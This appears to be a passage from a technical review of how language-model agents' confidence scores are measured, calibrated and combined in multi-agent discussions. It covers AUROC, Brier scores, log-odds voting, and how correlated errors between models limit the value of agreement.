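AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence ranks answers no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Agent A's confidence is always tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. Agent B's 15 right and 5 wrong answers form 75 pairs. Its ten right answers at 0.95 have higher confidence than all five wrong ones, which accounts for 50 pairs, and the other 25 are ties, so its AUROC is (50 + 12.5)/75, or 0.83.

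| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Result with a threshold of 0.90 | never stops | stops on half the questions, all correct |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to stop. A threshold of 0.75 or lower stops the discussion on every question, whether the answer is right or wrong, and any higher threshold never stops it. Agent B is badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.90 perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

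The Brier scores match because the score mixes both properties. When every answer in a bin has the same confidence, it splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar p_b - \bar y_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar y_b - \bar y)^2 \;+\; \bar y(1-\bar y).$$

The first sum is the penalty for poor calibration. The second is a reward for sorting the questions into groups with different accuracy, and the last term depends only on overall accuracy $\bar y$. The penalty and reward are both 0.0625 for Agent B and both zero for Agent A.

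### What recalibration can't do

Agent B's calibration is easy to fix. Replacing 0.95 with 1.0 and 0.85 with 0.5 lowers its ECE to 0 and its Brier score to 0.125. Its AUROC stays at 0.83, and the best threshold still selects the same ten answers. No such replacement can make agent A's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, because A reports 0.75 on all 20 questions and any rule would change every 0.75 to the same new number.

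The same is true of any recalibration $g$ that preserves order, meaning that $g(c_1) \ge g(c_2)$ whenever $c_1 \ge c_2$. The answers whose recalibrated score reaches some threshold are the same answers whose original confidence reached some other threshold. Recalibration can help a user estimate how accurate those answers are, but it can't select a better set of them. ReConcile's table of weights preserves order in this way. It can change the winner of a vote, because a vote adds the weights, but it can't turn an uninformative confidence score into a useful stopping signal.

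Using different rules for different kinds of question can get around this limit. If an agent is overconfident about law but not about arithmetic, lowering only its confidence scores on law questions changes the ranking of its answers and may improve discrimination over the whole mixture. The improvement comes from knowing the kind of question, which the original scores did not reflect.

### Accuracy at the stop

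What someone using a threshold wants to know is how often the answer is right when the rule fires. Three numbers determine this:

- $a$, the share of all answers that are right,
- $h$, the share of right answers whose confidence reaches the threshold,
- $f$, the share of wrong answers whose confidence reaches it.

Right answers that pass make up $ah$ of all questions, and wrong answers that pass make up $(1-a)f$. So

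$$\text{accuracy at the stop} = \frac{ah}{ah + (1-a)f}.$$

Suppose there are 400 questions, with $a = 0.75$ and $h = 0.95$. Of the 300 right answers, 285 pass the threshold. If $f = 0.80$, 80 of the 100 wrong answers also pass, and accuracy at the stop is 285/365, or 78 percent, only three percentage points above $a$. If $f = 0.20$, only 20 wrong answers pass, and accuracy is 285/305, or 93 percent.

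The formula is simpler in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

$$\text{odds at the stop} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{h}{f}.$$

The threshold multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $h/f$. If right and wrong answers pass at the same rate, accuracy at the stop equals the agent's original accuracy, however high the threshold is. The threshold's numerical value doesn't appear in the formula, so a system that stops at 0.95 is 95 percent accurate only if $a$, $h$ and $f$ produce that figure.

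With $h$ fixed at 0.95, harder questions reduce accuracy at the stop even if the agent's discrimination stays exactly the same:

| Share of answers that are right | Accuracy at the stop, f = 0.80 | Accuracy at the stop, f = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 98% |
| 75% | 78% | 93% |
| 50% | 54% | 83% |

For accuracy to reach 95 percent when discussion stops, right answers would have to pass the threshold about twice as often as wrong ones in the top row, 6 times as often in the middle row and 19 times as often in the bottom row. A threshold chosen using labelled questions can therefore give lower accuracy on harder ones.

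AUROC is related to $h$ and $f$ but can't replace them. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) explains that plotting $h$ against $f$ for every possible threshold gives a curve, and AUROC is the area under it. A stopping rule uses a single point on that curve. Suppose one agent gives a high score to 40 percent of its right answers and a low score to everything else, while another gives a low score to 40 percent of its wrong answers and a high score to everything else. Both have an AUROC of 0.70. If both are right on 75 percent of questions, stopping on the high score gives the first agent 100 percent accuracy on 30 percent of the questions and the second 83 percent accuracy on 90 percent of them. Which is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

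### How models compare

The early evidence was mixed. According to Lin and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when prompted suitably. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that self-reported confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, but Xiong and colleagues found that self-reports were often overconfident and that agreement among samples was more useful. The models in these studies are several generations old.

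Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models reported 88 percent confidence on average and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, where accuracy was 59 percent, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. Michael and colleagues attribute it partly to noise, because confidence that follows difficulty only loosely will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

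The LifeEval test varies difficulty while keeping everything else the same. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2 percent and the actual probability was 9.6 percent. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5 and 92.0 percent.

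Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on this test. The correlation between their stated confidence and the actual probability averaged 0.94, against 0.48 for ordinary chat models, and their ECE was 0.037 against 0.150. The two groups' guesses were almost equally good, so the difference was in the confidence estimates. However, LifeEval makes difficulty unusually easy to see, because the question states how close the guess has to be. A model that lowers its confidence for a one-year range may still report high confidence after making an algebra mistake. The chat group also included some much smaller models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

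Michael and colleagues also found that 91 percent of the chat models' confidence scores on LifeEval were multiples of 5 percent, compared with 61 percent for reasoning models. When scores cluster like this, raising a threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 may exclude many answers at once, while raising it further to 0.94 may change almost nothing.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 more recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, particular words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random among the four options and reporting 25 percent confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.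 Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Flash-Lite reported confidence either near 25 percent or above 80 percent for almost all its answers, and it was often wrong when it reported above 80 percent. Claude's confidence covered the whole range and was clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Because the Brier score depends partly on accuracy, each score here should be compared with what a constant confidence would have earned. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7 percent of the questions. If it had reported 0.827 every time, like agent A, it would have scored 0.143. It actually scored 0.103, which is better, so its confidence carried some information about individual questions. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5 percent right and had nearly the same Brier score,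 0.105, but a constant report of 0.705 would have scored 0.208. The volunteer's confidence therefore improved the score by 0.103, about two and a half times Gemini's improvement of 0.040.

The mixture of questions probably inflates everyone's scores for separating right answers from wrong ones, since it takes little self-knowledge to be less sure about a kiosk in Madrid than about a multiplication. Agents working on one type of problem would have to separate right from wrong within that type, which is harder.

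The Brier score of OpenAI's GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at the high setting. Higher accuracy could explain some of the improvement. Larger models also had lower Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. Newer models were not always better, as Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation.

### Poor calibration with useful ranking

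The clearest recent case of a model with bad calibration and some discrimination comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, each of which it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The model gave a probability for each problem, then spent up to three weeks on them. After problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated were removed, 87 remained. By the model's estimates, it would settle about 54 of these. It settled 9, with computer-checked proofs.

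Its average stated probability was 0.617 and its success rate was 0.103, for an ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351. Assigning every problem a probability of 0.103 would have given an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.093, but would not have helped anyone choose which problems to try. The model's estimates were somewhat useful for this, with an AUROC of 0.714. It succeeded on 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher, compared with about two expected from 17 picked at random.

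These counts supply all three numbers in the formula. The base rate $a$ is 9/87, $h$ is 4/9 and $f$ is 13/78, so solved problems passed the 0.75 threshold 2.7 times as often as unsolved ones. "Accuracy at the stop" is 4/17, or 24 percent. For it to reach the 75 percent that the threshold implies, solved problems would have had to pass 26 times as often as unsolved ones. Confidence can therefore rank problems well enough to help choose which to work on, yet be far too unreliable for deciding which answers to believe.

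With nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10 by the usual approximation, and the actual uncertainty is larger because several of the successes shared a method. The model also had to predict, before trying, whether it would find a proof, while an agent in a discussion rates an answer it has already worked out, which should be easier. The model listed only problems it rated at 0.5 or above, so we can't tell from this test how it would have ranked the ones it considered hopeless.

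### Guessing is a different measure

The AA-Omniscience benchmark, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. This estimates how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, though it is easy to mistake for a measure of calibration.

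Current models vary widely on this. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The benchmark's own page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists a lowest rate of 4 percent, shared by Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

None of these figures uses a model's stated confidence. A model that answered every question and reported 10 percent confidence in its wildest guesses could be perfectly calibrated and still have a hallucination rate of 100 percent. The rate also leaves out the questions that the model got right, so a model with a lower rate can give more wrong answers overall. If one model answers 80 percent of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half the rest, its hallucination rate is 50 percent, and 10 percent of its responses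 are wrong. If another answers 40 percent correctly and guesses wrongly on a quarter of the rest, its hallucination rate is only 25 percent, but 15 percent of its responses are wrong.

The rate resembles $f$ if choosing to answer counts as passing a threshold. But it leaves out $h$, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score of 0 percent. For a discussion in which every agent has to answer, a low rate is at most a hint that a model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Someone would still have to check whether its reported confidence reflects that ability.

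### Self-report against token probability

A single model's calibration can also depend on how its confidence is measured. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities but poorly calibrated self-reports, or the reverse, and asks researchers to state which they are testing.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) carefully compares confidence estimates from five open models on four sets of questions. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model wrote a short answer and a probability that the answer was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answers fixed and computed the probability of each answer's tokens after different pieces of text, including the bare question and the full prompt under which the model had written the answer. The table shows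 averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set.

| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The choice of text made no difference to ECE on average, but it determined whether token probability had a higher or lower AUROC than self-report. A researcher who looked only at calibration would have missed this change in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is what matters for a threshold. Larger models of up to 72 billion parameters were similarly sensitive to the text.

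Other comparisons differ on which source is better, partly because they measure different things. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of automated grading, found that self-reports had the lowest ECE, at 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement among samples and 0.235 for token probability. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence expressed in an answer's wording, on every dataset it used. That result may not hold for self-reports, because wording is different from a reported number.

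Michael and colleagues had planned a full comparison of stated confidence with token probabilities, but noticed that models that write out their reasoning often name the answer at the end of it, which inflates the probability of the answer token that follows. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and slightly less well calibrated. Kim and Kang's experiment used short answers, which avoided this problem, so its favorable result for token probability may not hold for agents that reason first.

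In a test closer to a discussion, Kim and Kang inserted an answer the model had not written and let it supply only the probability. Its confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones taken from other models' mistakes on the same question, and it favoured the model's own wrong answers. They didn't tell the model where the answer came from, and unlike an agent in a discussion, it saw no supporting reasons. Still, a model whose confidence reaches an AUROC of 0.70 on its own answers may not be able to judge other models' answers.

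### Training models to report their confidence

One remedy for unreliable confidence estimates is to train models to produce better ones, but ordinary training can make them worse. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences makes self-reports more overconfident, and Michael and colleagues suggest this could be because people prefer answers that sound sure. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) also attributes overconfidence to benchmarks that give zero for both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance, since a model then loses no points by guessing.

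*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) has the model answer a question and then write a number for its confidence. It changes the training reward to depend on both that number and whether the answer was right. The method needs only correct answers to the training questions, not labels for how confident the model should have been, which can't be observed directly.

This can work because some penalties are lowest on average when the report is honest. The squared error in the Brier score is one. Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $c$. The expected penalty is

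$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when $c = p$, so overstating or understating confidence raises the average penalty. With $p = 0.6$, the average penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.33 for reporting 0.9. Such a penalty also encourages discrimination. A model that is right 75 percent of the time and always reports 0.75 has an average penalty of 0.1875 per answer, which it can reduce only by distinguishing its more doubtful answers from the rest.

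*CALIBER* (2026) deals with confidence before and after a model reasons about the question. In a discussion, the earlier estimate could help decide whether a question needs several agents, and a stopping rule would use the later one.

Whether the benefit carries over to new tasks depends on what the model has learned. It could earn a good part of the reward by learning that it is right on about 60 percent of the training questions and lowering its confidence estimates to match. That would bring ECE close to zero on those questions, but it would add no discrimination and would leave the model underconfident on easier tasks and overconfident on harder ones. Or the model could learn to recognize signs of possible errors in its own work, such as a step it never checked, which might well be useful on other tasks. Either could lower ECE on the training tasks, so telling them apart would require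 measuring $h$ and $f$ before and after training, on a kind of question excluded from training.

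## Combining the confidence of several agents

When several agents have answered a question, a system has to choose one answer for the group. If it stops on a confidence threshold, it also needs an estimate of how likely that answer is to be correct. ReConcile's weighted vote chooses an answer and gives a margin, such as 1.0 to 0.8, but the margin isn't a probability.

### The best weights for a vote

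For yes/no questions, Nitzan and Paroush worked out in 1982 how much each vote should count. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) restates their result. If the voters make errors independently, and voter $i$ is right with a known probability $p_i$, the most accurate way to combine the votes is to give each one the weight

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

This is the log-odds of the voter's accuracy, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

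Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone votes. A voter who is right 90 percent of the time is nine times as likely to vote "yes" when the answer is "yes" as when it is "no". If the voters are independent, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. A vote that weights each voter by the logarithm of their ratio therefore picks whichever answer is more probable given all the votes.

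A voter with an accuracy of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, and one with an accuracy of 0.7 gets 0.85, so the more accurate voter outvotes two of the weaker ones. With an accuracy of 0.8, it would get a weight of 1.39 and lose to them. A voter that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, because on a yes/no question its vote is evidence for the other answer.

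The theorem uses each voter's overall accuracy, but a system can use an agent's confidence on the current question instead. The agent then has to be calibrated, because a report of 0.9 justifies a weight of 2.20 only if such reports are right nine times in ten. Calibration doesn't affect a threshold on a single agent's confidence, but it matters when a system adds scores from several agents, because an overconfident agent gets too much weight.

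### The ReConcile vote by log-odds

In the earlier ReConcile vote, one agent answered "yes" at 1.0 and the other two answered "no" at 0.85 and 0.75. ReConcile's table of weights made "yes" the winner. Under log-odds weighting, a report of 1.0 has infinite weight and would outvote any number of other agents. The two "no" votes have weights of 1.73 and 1.10, which sum to 2.83, or odds of 17 to 1 in favor of "no". If we take those two reports at face value, "yes" should win only when reports of 1.0 are right more than 94.4 percent (17/18) of the time.

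No language model is infallible, so a system using log-odds has to replace a confidence of 1.0 with a lower cap, and the choice of cap can decide the vote. "Yes" wins by 2.94 to 2.83 with a cap of 0.95, but "no" wins if the cap is 0.90.

The weights Chen and colleagues chose for ReConcile also make sense as log-odds on an unknown scale. Fixing the accuracy for one row of the table determines the accuracies for the others. Here are the implied accuracies under two assumptions about confidence reports between 0.8 and 0.9.

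| Reported confidence | Weight | Implied accuracy if reports of 0.8 to 0.9 are right 85% of the time | Implied accuracy if they are right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 97% | 84% |
| 0.9 to under 1.0 | 0.8 | 94% | 80% |
| 0.8 to under 0.9 | 0.5 | 85% | 70% |
| above 0.6 to under 0.8 | 0.3 | 74% | 62% |
| 0.6 or below | 0.1 | 59% | 54% |

The same weights are therefore right for both well-calibrated and very overconfident groups of agents. Multiplying every weight by the same constant never changes which answer wins, but it changes how likely that answer is to be right. In the example, "yes" won by 1.0 to 0.8. If the agents are independent, "yes" is 67 percent likely to be right when they are well calibrated and 58 percent likely when they are very overconfident.

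### Averaging probabilities or adding log-odds

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, describe two standard ways of turning several probabilities into one. Linear pooling averages the probabilities that the agents give to an answer. Logarithmic pooling combines their logarithms, which on a yes/no question means adding log-odds:

$$c_{\text{group}} = \sigma\Big(w \sum_i \pm \log\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

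The sign is plus for agents that support the answer and minus for those that oppose it, and $\sigma$ turns the total back into a probability. Setting $w$ to 1 treats the agents as independent. With two agents, setting $w$ to 0.5 averages their log-odds.

| Two agents' reports | Average probability | Log-odds added | Log-odds added, then halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "yes", 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.90 |
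| Both "yes", 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.931 | 0.79 |
| Both "yes", 0.99 and 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.993 | 0.92 |
| "Yes" at 0.9, "no" at 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.857 | 0.71 |

If two independent agents are each right on 90 percent of 1,000 yes/no questions, both are right on 810 and both are wrong on 10. They therefore agree on 820 questions and are right on 810 of those, which gives the figure of 0.988. If the second agent instead always repeats the first one's answer, its agreement adds no information, and the correct figure is 0.90, which is what halving the total log-odds gives.

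Averaging never makes a group more confident than its most confident member, so it can't count the same evidence twice. It also fails to count real support. In the second row, an independent agent that gives "yes" a confidence of 0.6 should make "yes" slightly more likely, but averaging cuts the confidence from 0.9 to 0.75.

A second agent can improve a group's confidence estimates without improving its answers. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds that the optimal vote between two voters is only as accurate as the better one, because the better voter wins every disagreement. If one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, the vote is right 90 percent of the time. But if their errors are independent, the vote is right 97 percent of the time when they agree and only 69 percent when they disagree. A system could therefore stop when they agree and continue when they disagree,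 which it couldn't do with the better voter's answer alone.

### What shared errors do to agreement

How much agreement is worth depends on how often both agents are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this in their study of pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the agents' error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the share of questions on which both are wrong is

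$$e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

The first term is what independent agents would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two agents. The table applies it to two agents that are each right on 90 percent of yes/no questions. The last column gives the value of $w$ that would produce the correct group confidence when both agents report 0.9.

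| Correlation between errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree | Correct $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 98.8% | 1 |
| 0.4 | 89% | 94.8% | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 96% | 91.5% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 100% | 90.0% | 0.5 |

As the correlation between agents rises, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A system that stops whenever they agree would therefore look more efficient, because it would stop sooner, but the answers it stopped on would be right less often.

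### A discount fitted to data

Elahi and colleagues estimated $w$ from data rather than assuming a correlation. They tested 30 pairs of small open models, six on each of five benchmarks: college-level exam questions, yes/no reading questions, hate-speech detection and two tests of identifying a writer's stance on a topic. They measured confidence either by asking the model to rate it from 0 to 10 or from the probabilities of the tokens in its response. They chose all the settings using labelled questions that were separate from the test questions.

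1. Both agents answer alone and give their confidence. They then read each other's answer and reasoning once, answer again and give a new confidence.
2. A recalibration rule fitted to each agent converts its raw scores into probabilities.
3. The system keeps an agent's revised answer only if its confidence has risen enough, measured in log-odds. Otherwise it goes back to the first answer. If the required rise were 0.5, an increase from 0.80 to 0.85 would be too small (0.35), while an increase from 0.80 to 0.90 would be enough (0.81).
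4. If the two remaining answers match, the system adds their log-odds. If they differ, it picks the more confident agent's answer and subtracts the other agent's log-odds.
5. It multiplies the result by the discount $w$ and converts it to a probability.

Without the discount, the group's confidence was too high. Elahi and colleagues fitted $w$ in 120 settings, one for each combination of model pair, confidence source and version of the method. The fitted value was below 1 in 118 of them, with a median of 0.65. For the version described here, the discount lowered the expected calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with self-reports.

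It did this with almost no change in how the answers ranked by confidence. Suppose that two agents, with confidence of 0.9 and 0.8, agree on one question and disagree on another. Their combined log-odds are 3.58 and 0.81, which correspond to confidence of 0.97 and 0.69. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.65 lowers the confidence to 0.91 and 0.63, but the order stays the same. This holds for any two questions because the discount is a single positive number. The winning answers don't change either, since the system chooses them before applying the discount.

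The discount preserves the order of the confidence estimates, so a threshold of 0.87 after the discount selects the same questions as a threshold of 0.95 before it. If the threshold stays at 0.95, the system stops less often, because a question then needs an undiscounted confidence of 0.989 to pass.

Elahi and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to dependence between the agents. The median of 0.65 is close to the value the table above gives for a correlation of 0.4, but this is weak support, because a discount below 1 would correct overconfidence from any cause. The third step may be another cause, because it keeps a revised answer when the agent's confidence has risen a lot, and some of those rises will be noise.

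Shared errors also make agents less reliable when they agree but make the better agent more reliable when they disagree, and a single discount can't reproduce both effects. If two agents have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, raising the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.4 reduces the accuracy of their shared answers from 97 to 92 percent. When they disagree, the better agent's accuracy rises from 69 to 80 percent, because the weaker agent now also makes most of the better agent's mistakes. A discount of 0.65 would lower the confidence in both cases. Fitting separate discounts for agreement and disagreement would be a simple improvement to test, and unlike a shared discount it could change the ranking.

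The method ranked answers well by confidence. Elahi and colleagues measured this by discarding the least confident answers first and averaging the accuracy of the remaining answers at each step. By this measure, the method beat the better single agent's first answers by a median of 6.1 points with token probabilities and 4.7 with self-reports. Average accuracy, measured by F1, changed by −0.9 to +3.4 points, depending on the benchmark and the source of confidence.

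Nearly all of the improvement in ranking was available without any discussion. When Elahi and colleagues combined the two agents' first answers in the same way, the full method was better by a median of only 0.08 points with token probabilities and 0.45 with self-reports. These medians don't support their description of combining first answers as substantially less effective. Keeping the discussion but leaving out the combination step worsened ranking by much more, 4.1 and 2.1 points. So for two agents and one exchange, a system meant mainly to produce a better confidence score could skip the discussion and generate half as many answers.

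*Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar discount inside a discussion. Each agent keeps a record of past discussions and uses it to judge how reliable the others have been in similar situations. In the paper's mathematical model, the influence of $m$ agents with the same misconception grows in proportion to $m$, and giving each of them a weight $\alpha$ below 1 reduces this to $\alpha m$. Five agents with a weight of 0.4 would have about as much influence as two at full weight. Because these weights differ between agents, they can change the answer as well as the confidence. The software can't set such weights inside a closed model, so it labels responses in the prompt as high or low confidence, and these labels may not have the same effect as the weights in the mathematical model.

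### How much copies of one model add

Copies of a model that answer separately can't influence one another, but their errors are still strongly correlated because a question that misleads one copy tends to mislead the others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that this correlation comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and that adding copies moves a vote's accuracy towards the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

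Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much combining copies of a model reduces error, using 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. On any one question, a model's answers scattered at random around their average, as independent answers should. But the average was usually wrong by much more than the scatter, and combining more copies doesn't correct that error. Teams of 30 copies had a median error only 1.7 percent lower than that of a single copy. If the copies had also been right on average, the error would have fallen by at least 74 percent.

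The usual way to summarise such results is the effective number of agents,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

where $N$ is the actual number and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. It is the number of independent agents whose average would be equally precise. Between copies of one model, Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.906, so 30 copies are worth 1.10 independent agents. However many copies a system adds, the number can't rise above $1/\rho$, which is also 1.10 here. Three rounds of discussion reduced the spread of the copies' answers by 93 percent but left the error they shared almost unchanged, so their closer agreement was no sign of greater accuracy.

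A model can consistently give the same answer and still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80 percent of the answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and these questions were hard for it, so the rate will be lower for current models.

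Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing anything else. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on graduate science questions, the match rate rose from 65 to 77 percent. Reasoning also reduced how often the models were wrong, and the benefit of voting stayed about the same overall.

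In Althoubi's experiments, weighting the copies' votes by confidence didn't reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. The weighted vote chose a different answer from the majority only 1.5 percent of the time, and was right in 56 percent of those cases. Weighting did help in the earlier result for GPT-4.1 nano, so the benefit probably depends on the model and the task. Weighting also has less potential to help among copies, because none of them is a better model than the others.

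### How much different models add

Different models are less correlated than copies of one model, but still far from independent. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared repeated answers from one model with answers from six different models of similar accuracy. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one text follows from another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The last column of the table gives the effective number for a group of three different models, calculated with the formula.

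| Study | Correlation within one model or family | Correlation between different models or families | What three different models are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, numerical estimates | 0.91 (copies) | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| Josef Chen, benchmark questions | 0.80 (copies) | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| *Hidden Clones*, images | 0.67 (same family) | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| Kohli, text judgements | not measured | 0.39 | 1.7 |
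| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, forecasts | not measured | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The correlations aren't strictly comparable, because some concern the size of an error and others only whether the answer was wrong. But they all imply that three different models are worth fewer than two independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation among human forecasters, so three of them would be worth between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters.

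Different company names don't guarantee different models. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. They found no public record of a direct connection between the two.

Mixing models helps most when they are about equally good. In Josef Chen's comparison of groups of three, the mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. But when Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models of varying quality, a majority vote scored below the group's best member by an average of 10 points on a hard benchmark and 2 points on an easier mix. Log-odds weights would make it harder for weaker models to outvote a stronger one.

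Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families reduces shared errors less than the drop in correlation suggests. They trained simple classifiers to read a model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity, then measured how often the readings from two models both accepted a false claim. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other type, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared false acceptances rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. This can happen because the shared error rate in the formula depends on the individual error rates as well as the correlation, so a more independent partner may be no improvement if it makes more mistakes.

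There may be better ways to choose a group of models than by the company that made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a file-compression program could compress their responses together. Responses that share more patterns compress better together. The comparison uses ordinary chat responses, so it requires no labelled questions. Groups of five models chosen to share few patterns gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under a majority vote than other groups of similar ability.

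### When the whole group is wrong

Josef Chen points out that the correlations between pairs of agents don't determine how often all the agents in a group are wrong at once. Suppose three agents answer four questions. They are all wrong on the first, and a different one of them is wrong on each of the others. Each agent is wrong half the time, and the correlation between any two is zero, but all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, twice the rate for fully independent agents. If instead all three are right on the first question and a different pair is wrong on each of the others, the error rates and correlations are the same, but the three are never all wrong at once.

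When Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2 percent. No vote or choice of weights could have produced the right answer to those 17 problems, because no model had given it. On graduate science questions with four options, at least one model got each question right, but when Chen removed the options, all the models failed on 10 of 79. With enough models, at least one will usually pick the right option by luck, so multiple-choice tests can make a group look safer than it would be on open questions.

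To judge a stopping rule that waits for unanimity, we need to know how often unanimous answers are right, which Kohli measured. Individually, the nine judges were right about 68 percent of the time. If they had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 290 of those, or 90.9 percent. Many of the items were ones on which people disagree, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the 29 errors may be defensible readings. The gap is still too large to ignore. Changing the weights didn't close it, and even with access to the correct answers, the standard methods that Kohli tried recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy that the panel had lost through correlated errors.

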